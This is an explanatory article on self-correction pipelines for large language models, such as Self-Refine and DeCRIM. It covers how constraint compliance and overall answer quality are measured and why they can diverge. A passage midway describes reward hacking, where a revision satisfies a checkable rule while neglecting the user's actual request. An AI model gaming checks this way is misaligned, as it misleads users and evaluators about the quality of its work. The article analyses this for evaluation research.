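# The trade-off between following explicit instructions and overall response quality in self-correction pipelines

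## What are a self-correction pipeline, a constraint and overall quality?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its first reply often misses part of what the user wanted, and a self-correction pipeline is a procedure for finding and fixing these faults before the user sees them. A critic, which may be a model or an ordinary program, looks for faults in the draft, and the LLM then rewrites the draft to remove them. Developers have built such pipelines for code and mathematics as well as prose. Many instructions include conditions, such as a word limit or a banned phrase. A pipeline for these instructions keeps revising until the critic finds that every condition is met or the allowed number of rounds runs out.

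Researchers count how many conditions the answer meets, and they ask people or another model to judge how good it is as a whole. Revision sometimes improves both assessments, but sometimes it raises the count and lowers the overall judgment.

### Requests and constraints

In *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who wants a funny, mean Twitter post that makes fun of humanity and promotes AI, with a holiday theme and no hashtags. They gave this instruction to GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and the small open model Mistral 7B. All four models wrote a joke about humans and the holidays but added hashtags, including "#NoTagNeeded" at the end of GPT-4-Turbo's post.

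The request is what the user wants done, in this case a post that mocks humanity and promotes AI. The constraints are the stated conditions on the answer: the tone, the theme and the ban on hashtags. Compliance is the extent to which an answer satisfies its constraints. The four posts did what the request asked and arguably got the tone and theme right, so each complied in part and broke the one rule that anybody could check at a glance. (Ferraz and colleagues call the request the "task". They also recognise "context", meaning material such as a paper that the user wants summarised, and fold it into the task in their experiments.)

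The line between a request and its constraints is partly a matter of choice. In RealInstruct, a dataset that Ferraz and colleagues built from real users' instructions, one person wants a blog post that answers questions about toasters, such as how long they last and which ones use the least electricity. The dataset records the request as a blog post about toasters and treats the questions as constraints. A post that violated all of those constraints would be useless to that user, so its quality depends heavily on compliance. The hashtag ban is different, because a post can be funny or dull whether or not it obeys the ban. About 26% of the 1,055 constraints in RealInstruct's test set require the response to include some particular thing. Ferraz and colleagues estimate that 30% of real users' requests carry at least one constraint of any kind.

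### The loop of draft, critique and revision

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, divides the usual self-correction procedure into an initial response, feedback on that response, and refinement. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) built an early version in *Self-Refine*, where a single model carries out every step using three different prompts. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a more recent survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), credits them with formalising the pattern.

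Self-Refine runs as follows. The model M receives an input x and writes a draft, y₀. A second prompt has M write feedback on the draft, fb₀, and the examples in that prompt steer it towards feedback that points at particular phrases and proposes a concrete change. A third prompt then has M write a new version. This prompt includes the whole history, so that at round t the revision is

y₍t+1₎ = M(x, y₀, fb₀, …, y₍t₎, fb₍t₎).

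The loop ends when the feedback contains a signal to stop or after a maximum number of rounds, which Madaan and colleagues set at four. One of their examples starts with a short program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback is that this is slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n+1)/2, which the revised program uses.

The procedure improved results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. One task required the model to include 20 to 30 given concepts in its text, which is effectively a constraint, and GPT-4's score on it rose from 15 to 45. The procedure barely improved results on mathematics. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good, and the refiner (the model in its rewriting role) has nothing to correct when the feedback identifies no faults.

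Much therefore depends on what serves as the critic. Using the same model avoids the need for a second one, in the hope that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that simply prompting a model to criticise itself works in general. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to the method, such as those whose answers can be split into parts and verified separately. Tayal and colleagues describe the underlying problem as circularity, meaning that a critic with the same blind spots as the writer will miss the same mistakes.

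A developer can instead train a model for the job. Ferraz and colleagues did this by fine-tuning Mistral, or training it further, on verdicts and reasoning from GPT-4-Turbo. Another option is to have a stronger model criticise a weaker one, as when GPT-4 reviews Mistral's answers. The last option is a verifier, a program that counts the words or searches the text for the "#" character and returns the same verdict every time. Ferraz and colleagues tried critics of all these kinds in one pipeline and found that better criticism improved compliance more than any other component did. A verifier is the most dependable critic within its range, but it can only check conditions that can be written as code, such as whether the holiday post contains a hashtag, and not whether the post is mean enough.

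### Counting satisfied constraints

There are two standard ways to turn verdicts on constraints into a score. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of instructions for which the answer satisfies every constraint. Constraint-level accuracy is the share of constraints satisfied across all instructions. If vᵢ is 1 when the answer meets constraint i and 0 when it doesn't, an instruction with k constraints scores v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ at the instruction level, so one missed constraint makes the score zero.

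If a model meets three of the four constraints in one instruction and both constraints in another, its instruction-level accuracy is 50%, because it fully satisfies only one of the two instructions. Its constraint-level accuracy is 83%, because it satisfies five of the six constraints. A revision that fixes the missed constraint raises instruction-level accuracy to 100% and constraint-level accuracy by 17 points. But if the draft had missed two constraints in the first instruction and the revision had fixed only one, instruction-level accuracy would have stayed at 50%.

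The gap between the two figures widens as the number of constraints grows. A model that met each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all five constraints in an instruction 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known test of this kind, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts, most with one or two constraints, drawn from 25 types that a short program can check. Some set a minimum number of words or require a keyword to appear a given number of times. Others forbid commas, or require the whole answer to be in lowercase or in JSON (a data format that other programs can read). Zhou and colleagues made the prompts by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to a basic task. They used a model to help remove illogical combinations and to rephrase the remaining prompts,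 then checked and edited every prompt by hand. As of November 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% at the instruction level, which the paper calls "prompt-level" accuracy, and 83.6% at the constraint level, which it calls "inst-level" accuracy.

Even mechanical checking involves some judgment. Suppose a prompt requires an email to end with a certain postscript, and the model writes the postscript in bold. The asterisks that mark bold type prevent an exact match, though a reader would say the model had followed the instruction. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a "loose" score next to the strict one. To compute it, the program also checks the answer with the formatting marks, the first line or the last line removed. The loose score can also be wrong, because an answer that is too long may pass once its first line is removed.

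Program checks caught on because human evaluation is slow, expensive and hard for another team to reproduce, while a model's verdict is only as good as the model. Zhou and colleagues made this case in 2023, and *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) still gives cost and poor reproducibility as the reasons for switching to program checks. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) called IFEval the most popular benchmark of its type, but said models had quickly saturated it. According to Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, frontier models now score close to perfect on it. On the harder conversations that Xu and colleagues built, with one to three constraints spread over four to ten user turns, the best model satisfied every program-checked constraint only 48.4% of the time.

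IFEval's programs don't check whether an answer is correct. One of its example prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where and in what year, with a limit of fewer than 487 words. The model answers John Gamgee, London, 1876, and passes because the answer is short enough. An equally short reply that named the wrong man and the wrong city would also have passed. IFEval's constraints are also not very typical of what people ask for. Ferraz and colleagues found that only 6.3% of the constraints in RealInstruct belong to any of IFEval's 25 types, and that 11 of the types never appear there.

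### Judging the whole answer

Overall quality is how helpful, accurate, relevant and thorough a response is as a whole. No short program can measure it, so researchers use human raters or, much more cheaply, an LLM judge, which is a language model that rates or compares responses. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of LLM judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They compared GPT-4's verdicts on answers to open-ended questions with those of human experts, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time on opening questions, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. That is good evidence that a judge can stand in for a human rater on average, though the researchers also found that judges tend to favour longer answers and whichever answer they see first. They also note that their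 method combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict, so it is impossible to tell from a low mark which of them suffered.

An LLM judge can also decide whether an answer meets a single constraint, such as a tone or an intended audience, in which case it measures compliance rather than overall quality. Xu and colleagues recommend using programs to check format constraints and judges to check softer ones like these. When they had three judges mark the same answers, a model's score shifted by 5 to 9 points depending on the judge, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

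In independent scoring, which Zheng and colleagues call "single answer grading", the judge sees one response at a time and gives it a mark on a scale, for example from 1 to 10. This method needs only one mark per answer, however many answers there are. However, two answers that differ slightly may get the same mark, and the marks may drift if the researchers change the judge. When Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's marks into verdicts on pairs, agreement with the experts on opening questions was 60% with ties included, compared with 66% when GPT-4 had seen both answers side by side.

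In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same instruction and picks the better one or declares a tie. Ranking ten models this way involves 45 pairs per instruction, but evaluating a self-correction pipeline involves only one, the draft and its revision. The result is usually reported as a win rate, the share of comparisons that one side wins, which is hard to interpret unless the researchers explain how they handled ties. Because the judgment is relative, a revision can win even when both responses are poor.

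### A higher count and a worse answer

The model could revise the holiday post by deleting "#NoTagNeeded" and leaving the rest alone, which would improve the post by any standard. Or it could start again and write a bland season's greeting with no hashtag. A verifier that checks for hashtags gives both revisions the full score. A judge that compares each revision with the draft may well rate the first above the draft and the second below it.

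This is a mild case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what its designers wanted it to capture. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIFT* that the design of IFEval and its successors allows this, because the score does not reflect the main task and a model can satisfy the constraints while neglecting what the user asked for. Conversely, people can prefer a response that does not follow the instructions. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, a 2026 paper on checking compliance automatically, rejects an existing test set of paired answers because "preference does not indicate instruction following".

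It is still odd that the two measures move in opposite directions, because the user asked for no hashtags and a sensible judge should count their removal in the revision's favour. Ferraz and colleagues even instructed their judge to favour the response that better follows the user's instructions. If the revision still loses, either the rewriting damaged something more important than the constraint it repaired, or the judge got the comparison wrong. Madaan and colleagues had already noticed the first possibility in Self-Refine, where a new version could improve in one respect and decline in another. Ferraz and colleagues found that, with most of the critics they tried, compliance rose on both test sets, yet the judge favoured the revisions on real users' instructions and the original drafts on IFEval.

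## What did the DeCRIM experiment find about compliance and quality?

The DeCRIM (Decompose, Critique and Refine) pipeline produced this split result. Ferraz and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, published it in November 2024. It is the clearest case of one team measuring both compliance and overall quality on the same revisions.

The experiment used models that are now old: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 wrote and rewrote the answers, and the strongest critics were versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a pipeline built today would perform. The pattern in the percentages and the gaps in what the study measured are more useful.

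### Decompose, critique and refine

Ferraz and colleagues added the sentence "Make sure to follow all the provided constraints" to the instruction before Mistral wrote its first answer. On real users' instructions, that sentence alone raised instruction-level accuracy from 75.2% to 76.8%. They therefore used it for all the drafts and measured every later gain against those drafts.

A decomposer then turns the instruction into a numbered list of constraints. Mistral can do this itself, guided by five worked examples, or the researchers can supply the human-verified list that comes with the dataset. The critic reasons briefly about each constraint in turn and decides whether the draft follows it. If the draft follows every constraint, it goes to the user unchanged. Otherwise, Mistral rewrites it and the critic checks it again, for up to 10 rounds.

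The prompt Mistral receives for the rewriting step contains the instruction, the latest answer, a line of feedback and the request "Please correct the AI response according to the feedback provided." A template fills the feedback line with the number of violated constraints and their wording. For the holiday post, the line would give the count as one and quote the ban on hashtags. The prompt omits the critic's reasoning, so it identifies the violated constraint but not where in the answer the violation occurs.

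The prompt also includes no request to keep the draft's good parts. The instruction still includes the constraints that the draft already met, so a capable model might infer that it should only delete one hashtag, but a completely new post would be an equally valid response. A later pipeline, from *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025), changes only the faulty parts of an answer, because regenerating all of it often breaks constraints that the earlier version had met.

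Unlike Self-Refine, DeCRIM also leaves earlier versions out of the prompt. In the fifth round, Mistral corrects its fourth revision without access to the original draft. If it cut a good joke in round two, the later prompts would not include the joke for it to restore.

### Four critics

The researchers varied the critic more than any other part of the pipeline. The cheapest critic was Mistral judging its own answers. The next cheapest was the fine-tuned Mistral, whose training data covered 2,500 constraints and cost about $30 in GPT-4-Turbo fees. They also tried GPT-4 as a critic, but only on IFEval.

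These critics differ a lot in how well they spot violations. Ferraz and colleagues labelled 982 constraints by hand as satisfied or not and compared the models' judgments with the labels. They measured the F1 score for violated constraints, which falls when a critic misses violations or raises false alarms. Mistral scored 21.9 out of 100, the fine-tuned Mistral 39.5 and GPT-4-Turbo 65.5.

For the last option, an ideal critic that the paper calls an "oracle", the scorer also served as the critic. GPT-4-Turbo both scored and criticised the answers to real users' instructions, and a lenient version of the checking program did both jobs on IFEval. Answers leave the loop as soon as they pass, so further rounds can hardly lower the score. The result is an upper bound on how often Mistral can pass when it is told exactly what the scorer marked as wrong. On real users' instructions, some answers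 probably passed because GPT-4-Turbo misjudged them.

### RealInstruct and IFEval

Ferraz and colleagues built RealInstruct from a public collection of conversations between users and AI assistants. They kept only the user's first message, dropped non-English messages and requests for code, and used a model to find the messages with constraints. GPT-4 then split each instruction into a request and a list of constraints. The researchers checked the 302 instructions in the test set by hand and had to correct 42.4% of GPT-4's splits. The test set averages 3.5 constraints per instruction, compared with 1.4 in IFEval.

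One RealInstruct user wanted a list of 10 challenging vocabulary words for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, each with a definition and an example sentence. If the draft leaves out a definition, adding it makes the list more useful. Many of the constraints that Zhou and colleagues chose for IFEval are different. They may require the whole answer to be in double quotation marks, or a particular letter to appear a set number of times, which rarely makes the answer more useful for anything else. The small overlap between the datasets reflects this difference. Even word limits, which are easy to check and common in tests, make up only 2.7% of what RealInstruct's users asked for.

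The datasets also define compliance differently. GPT-4-Turbo's instructions for RealInstruct include a rule that a "constraint is not satisfied if the response does not perform the main task". Under this rule, a holiday post that dropped the hashtags and also didn't make fun of humanity should fail. Compliance on RealInstruct therefore depends partly on performing the main task, and a revision that neglects the task should score lower on both compliance and quality. IFEval's programs don't check whether the response performs the main task. The IFEval figures are probably loose scores, because the GPT-4 result that Ferraz and colleagues quote for comparison is Zhou and colleagues' loose score.

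### How the researchers compared draft and revision

The quality check was meant to ensure that the pipeline did not make answers worse. The judge was the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2, an open model for evaluating other models' answers that Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) introduced in *PROMETHEUS 2*. Given the instruction, the first draft and the final revision, it chose the better answer or declared a tie. It was prompted to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard length.

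To guard against position bias, Ferraz and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order reversed, and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. This precaution is sensible, but it means a tie can reflect either two equally good answers or an inconsistent judge.

The check covered only answers that the pipeline had revised. The critic triggered a revision on about 25% of instructions, so for most instructions the user would have received the draft, and the win rates exclude those cases.

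Prometheus 2 is a middling judge. When Kim and colleagues tested the 7B version on pairs of answers that people had already compared, it agreed with the human verdict 70.8% of the time, excluding ties, while a version of GPT-4 agreed 79.9% of the time. They had trained it only to pick one of the two answers, and Ferraz and colleagues added the option of a tie. Prometheus 2 is also built from Mistral 7B, the same model family that wrote the answers in the DeCRIM experiment. A bias toward Mistral's style shouldn't favour either side in any obvious way, because Mistral wrote both answers, but it would be a serious problem in a comparison between Mistral and another model.

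### Results by critic

The table gives instruction-level accuracy after revision, with the change from the draft in percentage points, and the share of revised answers that won or lost against their drafts. The rest were ties. Each row reports the setup's best round, from the second to the tenth, which slightly inflates the results. The Self-Refine row uses an adaptation of the earlier method, in which Mistral criticises its whole answer without going through the constraints one by one.

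| Critic | List of constraints | RealInstruct: accuracy (%) | RealInstruct: won / lost (%) | IFEval: accuracy (%) | IFEval: won / lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (draft only) | – | 76.8 | – | 60.1 | – |
| Self-Refine | None | 77.2 (+0.4) | 22.1 / 21.2 | 59.5 (−0.6) | 21.3 / 20.8 |
| Mistral | Mistral's own | 75.2 (−1.6) | 36.7 / 22.4 | 60.1 (0.0) | 17.1 / 30.6 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | Mistral's own | 80.5 (+3.7) | 37.1 / 22.0 | 60.8 (+0.7) | 17.1 / 29.5 |
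| Mistral | Human-verified | 78.5 (+1.7) | 24.0 / 24.0 | 62.3 (+2.2) | 17.6 / 28.1 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | Human-verified | 82.4 (+5.6) | 34.3 / 22.2 | 64.9 (+4.8) | 18.2 / 30.9 |
| GPT-4 | Human-verified | Not tried | Not tried | 68.2 (+8.1) | 13.8 / 34.6 |
| Ideal | Human-verified | 93.7 (+16.9) | 33.3 / 22.2 | 80.4 (+20.3) | 20.4 / 30.6 |

(The paper's abstract reports relative gains, so the "7.3%" improvement that it gives for RealInstruct is the 5.6-point gain in the table.)

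The effect of revision on quality depended on the dataset. On RealInstruct, the revised answers never lost more often than they won. On IFEval, all six versions of DeCRIM lost more often than they won, usually by more than 10 points. Both tests used the same writer, rewriting prompt and judge. Running only one of them would have led to a confident but misleading conclusion about whether self-correction lowers quality.

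The loss in quality also didn't grow steadily with the gain in compliance. On IFEval, the ideal critic produced by far the largest compliance gain, but its losing margin, 20.4% won to 30.6% lost, was narrowly the smallest of the six. With Mistral as its own critic and decomposer, accuracy didn't change, and the margin was slightly worse. GPT-4 as critic had the worst margin, with five losses for every two wins, though its compliance gain was a middling 8.1 points.

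The RealInstruct results also show no consistent pattern between compliance and quality. When Mistral made its own list and criticised its own answers, instruction-level accuracy fell by 1.6 points, but its revisions won 36.7% of comparisons and lost 22.4%, one of the best results in the table. Giving it the human-verified list raised accuracy but removed the quality advantage. These margins are based on few answers, so chance may explain some of the differences between rows.

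The rows are also hard to compare because each critic sends a different set of drafts for revision. An ideal critic picks the drafts that fail, while Mistral as critic picks many that don't. Ferraz and colleagues say poor feedback leads the pipeline to rewrite good answers and leave bad ones alone. A row's win rate therefore depends on both which drafts the critic chose and how well Mistral rewrote them, and the paper does not give the number of revised answers for each row.

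Self-Refine is the closest thing to a control. Its revisions were about as good as the drafts on both datasets, so rewriting alone did not lower the quality of Mistral's answers on IFEval. Quality dropped when Mistral rewrote its answers to fix a list of violated constraints. However, Self-Refine reached its best result after two rounds, while the DeCRIM versions took four to ten, so the number of rewrites may explain the difference.

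### The researchers' explanation

Ferraz and colleagues begin their discussion of these results by saying that DeCRIM improves response quality, and add that it maintains or improves quality in most cases. This is true even on IFEval if ties count as maintaining quality, since the revisions lost at most 34.6% of the time. But if ties are counted that way, revision also left quality the same or lower in at least 78% of the IFEval comparisons. Comparing wins with losses is more informative, and on IFEval DeCRIM always had more losses than wins.

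The DeCRIM paper explains the losses by saying that quality improved when a revision fixed the constraint but could suffer when an answer went through many revisions. IFEval has more constraints that are difficult or impossible to meet, so more of its answers are revised repeatedly and get worse.

Counts calculated from the ideal critic's results fit this account. Since that critic is also the scorer, it should send back exactly the drafts that fail. On RealInstruct that is about 70 of the 302 drafts, and Mistral eventually fixed about 51 of them, or 73%. On IFEval it is about 216 of the 541 drafts, and Mistral fixed about 110, or 51%. The other 106 or so kept failing, and each failure meant another rewrite.

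On IFEval, about 66 of the 216 revised answers lost to their drafts, but the published figures don't show how many of those 66 Mistral had successfully fixed. If all 66 were among the answers it never managed to fix, then successful repairs did not lower quality, and the problem was a loop that ran too long rather than a trade-off between compliance and quality. If all 66 were among the 110 answers it did fix, then achieving compliance often made the answer worse. Ferraz and colleagues mention a strong correlation between successful revisions and better quality, which favours the first possibility, but they give no figure for it. They also don't break down the verdicts by the number of rounds, the type of constraint or whether the revision succeeded. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

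Only about 44 of the revised IFEval answers won, so at least 66 of the 110 repaired answers failed to beat a draft that had broken a constraint. Prometheus 2, the judge, was prompted to reward compliance, so either the repair damaged something else in most of those answers or it had little effect on the verdicts. The pattern is milder on RealInstruct, where at least 28 of the 51 repaired answers did not win.

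The quality losses don't simply track the number of rounds. The GPT-4 setup, which had the worst quality, reached its best accuracy at round four, while the ideal critic took eight rounds and the fine-tuned critic took ten. This is weak evidence against the explanation that repeated rewriting lowers quality, because these figures show when accuracy peaked, not how many times a typical answer was rewritten. Ferraz and colleagues also report that most revisions took place in the first round.

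Frontier models now satisfy nearly all of IFEval's constraints, so most of them are not "unachievable", though they were hard for Mistral 7B. A stronger refiner would fix more answers on the first attempt and have fewer chances to make them worse. If the explanation is right, much of the loss on IFEval should therefore disappear with better models.

Either of two other factors could explain the difference between the datasets, even if repeated revision had no effect. RealInstruct's constraints more often require content that the user wants, and its scoring rule penalises a revision that abandons the request. The researchers could have separated these explanations by keeping the requests the same and varying only the constraints, or by reporting the quality of answers that needed exactly one rewrite.

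### Writing a new answer instead of revising

The pipeline could also discard a failed answer and have the model start again. In an appendix, Ferraz and colleagues compare DeCRIM with this approach, which they call generate-and-rank. Mistral generates a new answer in each of up to 10 rounds, while the researchers vary the prompt and the amount of randomness. The critic indicates only whether an answer meets all the constraints, and the process stops at the first one that does.

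With the ideal critic, the two methods came out nearly level:

| Method and critic | RealInstruct accuracy (%) | IFEval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 76.8 | 60.1 |
| Revising, Mistral as critic | 78.5 | 62.3 |
| New answers, Mistral as critic | 76.5 | 59.5 |
| Revising, ideal critic | 93.7 | 80.4 |
| New answers, ideal critic | 92.8 | 81.7 |

All the pipeline rows here use the human-verified list of constraints. With Mistral as the critic, new answers were no better than the drafts, since a poor critic will reject good answers and accept bad ones whatever the method. Revising the drafts with the same critic helped slightly. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that DeCRIM copes better with weak feedback. The table supports this, but a gain of two points is weak evidence.

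When Mistral generated new answers on IFEval, it produced a fully compliant one for 81.7% of the prompts within its allotted tries, without feedback on what was wrong with the previous ones. So the constraints were too hard for it in at most about 100 of the 541 prompts under these settings.

The appendix reports no quality scores, though the researchers had all the texts needed to produce them and this is the comparison where they would have been most useful. A new answer responds to the user's instruction rather than to a list of faults, and no earlier text constrains it. If new answers satisfied the IFEval constraints as often as revisions did and the judge found them as good as the original drafts, the revision process would be the cause of the lost quality. If the new answers lost to the drafts by the same margin as the revisions, the constraints themselves would be the more likely cause.

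The appendix also repeats the compliance tests on two other small models, Vicuna and Zephyr, again without a quality check, so all the study's evidence about quality comes from responses written by a single model. With perfect feedback, Vicuna's compliance rose from 57.6% to 91.7% on RealInstruct, but only from 36.0% to 47.0% on IFEval. On IFEval, telling Vicuna exactly which constraint it had broken was often not enough to get the error fixed.

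### Later tests with newer models

DeCRIM also improved compliance on a stronger model. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it with GPT-4o for up to six rounds, and it needed about four on average. The share of constraints satisfied rose from 78.9% to 86.2% on IFEval and by about eight points on two tests with more complicated instructions. Zhao and colleagues were comparing DeCRIM with their own competing method, which adds clarifying constraints to the instruction before the model writes anything. They found that DeCRIM did worst when constraints conflicted.

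In the rerun, three professional linguists also rated answers for compliance, helpfulness and overall quality. The researchers' own method raised both GPT-4o's compliance rating, from 3.21 to 4.29 out of 5, and its helpfulness rating, from 4.15 to 4.37. But they left DeCRIM out of this part of the study, so the rerun updates only the original result on compliance.

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that the choice of Mistral 7B mattered. *CriticGen* (2026) compares several models as refiners, checking each revised answer against the original on one criterion at a time. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, the next version of DeCRIM's writer, performed worst, making the answer worse in 27.4% of cases. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger open model, did so in 4.3%. These results cover single criteria, not the whole answer, but a refiner that so often damages the aspect it is meant to improve will probably damage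 others too.

Mistral's poor results as its own critic may also be out of date. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that models now improve on their first answers without outside feedback, most consistently on tasks where the answer is easy to verify. Its tasks included following explicit constraints. Some models still revised their answers too much, as Ferraz and colleagues suspected Mistral did.

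## Why can adding a constraint make an answer worse?

In the DeCRIM experiment, Mistral saw the constraints before it wrote its first draft, so the results don't show how good its answer would have been without them. Other researchers have directly compared answers written with and without a constraint, using no critic and no revision. They found that adding a constraint often makes the answer worse, sometimes by much more than following the constraint requires.

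### The best answer under a constraint

Some constraints have an unavoidable cost, for a reason that has nothing to do with language models. Let Q(y) be the quality of an answer y judged on the request alone, with no credit for compliance. Let A be the set of all possible answers and C the set of those that satisfy the constraint. Every answer in C is also in A, so

max Q(y) for y in C ≤ max Q(y) for y in A.

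The best compliant answer is as good as the best answer overall if a best answer already complies, and worse otherwise. A ban on hashtags probably doesn't make the best holiday post any less funny, because the funniest possible post is unlikely to need one. Each further constraint can remove answers from C, the set of compliant answers, but can't add any, so the best answer left stays as good or gets worse.

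Pyatkin and colleagues give a harsher example, a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear more than once. A recipe normally names the mascarpone in both the ingredient list and the instructions, but this one can use the word only once, and the same applies to "eggs", "minutes" and "the". Even the best such recipe would be harder to cook from than an ordinary one. Pyatkin and colleagues say that many models write the usable recipe and repeat words, while models trained on verifiers tend to obey the constraint.

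*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of the models that developers use to score answers, leaves out the strictest constraints on wording because they lowered the quality of answers too much. One required each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. According to the paper, it also isn't clear in advance whether a poor answer that satisfies a constraint is better than a good one that misses it.

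The inequality holds only if compliance doesn't affect the judge's score. If it does, an answer that follows the constraint can score higher than a better-written one that doesn't.

The inequality also concerns the best possible answer, which models rarely write, so a constraint can improve what a model actually produces by steering it away from a bad habit. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested this on 115 benchmark problems where large models did worse than small ones. Limiting answers to 50 words on mathematics problems, or 10 on reading comprehension, raised the large models' accuracy by 26 percentage points across the 115 problems. Hakim argues that these models elaborate too much and introduce errors as they go. But Hakim chose the problems from a pool of 1,485 because the large models had done badly on them, so almost any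 change to the prompt might have helped a little, and the gain doesn't show what a word limit does on average. Reading comprehension didn't benefit in the same way, and there the gap between large and small models grew slightly.

A model's answers can therefore be better or worse than the unavoidable loss in quality alone would make them. To isolate the avoidable loss, researchers need constraints that cause no unavoidable loss.

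### Constraints the model had already met

In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave each model problems in mathematics, programming and multi-hop question answering, which involves combining several facts, and kept only the problems it solved. From each correct answer they extracted five constraints, covering its length, a keyword, its method, its style and its structure. For example, a 20-sentence solution might yield the constraint "write at least 18 full sentences". They checked 200 of the constraints by hand and found that 195 matched the answers they came from.

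They then added all five constraints to the original problem and gave it to the same model again. The model had already written a correct answer that met them, so it could have scored full marks by repeating that answer. SustainScore is the share of previously solved problems that the model solves again with the constraints added. A model that solves 80 problems without constraints and 72 of the same 80 with them has a SustainScore of 90%.

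All 21 models scored below 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 91.4% across the three areas, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did worst, averaging 64.1%. The largest drops were in programming. GPT-4.1 mini solved only 50.8% of its programming problems again, although its instruction-level accuracy on IFEval was 90.9%. A high compliance score evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can comply and do the task at the same time.

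Adding constraints also makes the prompt longer, so Qi and colleagues had six of the models solve the mathematics problems again after padding them to the length of the constrained versions without changing their meaning. On average, the models solved 94.6% of the problems again after the padding and 89.4% with added constraints. The researchers call the first loss negligible, but it is about half as large as the second. One likely reason for the loss from padding is that the test includes only problems the model got right the first time, so any change to the prompt can only lower the score. The researchers didn't run this check on programming or question answering, where the losses were larger.

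The researchers tried putting the constraints first, telling the model to prioritise the correct solution, and telling it to think before writing an answer that met the constraints, but none of these changes helped consistently. In another test on mathematics, they required answers to include between one and 16 keywords. The models included them more than 94% of the time on average but solved only 84% of the problems again. Most of this drop occurred with the first five keywords.

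The researchers read 50 failed answers to find out what went wrong. Some contained faulty reasoning. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly worked out that they had 40, 36 and 46. It wrote a long solution with headings and a verification section, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

Other answers had the right solution but broke a requirement of the original task. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a correct function to test whether two intervals overlap, but an added constraint required the keyword "close" in a function or variable name. Gemini put it in the function's name, which the original task had specified, and the program failed. Errors like this matter to anyone who wants to run the code, but they don't mean the constraint made the model worse at programming. They may explain part of the large drop in programming.

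Qi and colleagues suggest that models fail because they attend too much to the constraints. A model's attention weights show how strongly it draws on each earlier piece of text as it writes the next one. In seven models working on mathematics, the weights on the constraints were higher in failed answers than in successful ones, especially towards the end. This is only a correlation. A model may attend more to the constraints because its answer has already gone wrong, and the researchers didn't test whether reducing this attention restored accuracy.

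SustainScore has a gap too, because it doesn't penalize models for ignoring the constraints. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, kept 95.8% of its performance in mathematics, more than a standard model built on the same base. But it scored only 52.8% on IFEval, compared with 87.4% for the standard model. It may have done well on SustainScore partly because it often ignored the constraints.

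### Trivial bans and shorter answers

Problems with a single correct answer can't show whether an explanation has become thinner or less useful. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, studied open-ended questions instead. They wrote 40 prompts, such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms" and "How can I improve my public speaking skills?", and added a ban to each. Six bans covered commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", and linking words such as "however". The other two banned commas together with either colons or lists. None of the bans limits what an answer can say, and a skilled writer could obey most of them with little loss.

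The researchers tested seven instruction-tuned models. An LLM judge compared answers with and without the ban side by side and rated each one's comprehensiveness from 1 to 10. With GPT-4o as the judge, the ban lowered the average rating by between 17% for Mistral 7B and 48% for Qwen2.5-7B. (The 14% at the low end of the paper's headline range comes from a different judge, GPT-4o-mini.) The unrestricted answer won between 78% and almost 100% of the comparisons, depending on the model. Llama 3.3 70B's average rating fell by 35%, more than that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

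The table shows the three models the researchers studied most closely, along with their base versions, which were trained only to continue text. The length figures come from a smaller test with 10 prompts and two bans.

| Model | Comprehensiveness, tuned | Comprehensiveness, base | Claims kept, tuned | Length kept, written under the ban | Length kept, written freely then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
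| Mistral 7B | −17% | −11% | 54% | 52% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −26% | −8% | 57% | 49% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −48% | +7% | 38% | 13% | 59% |

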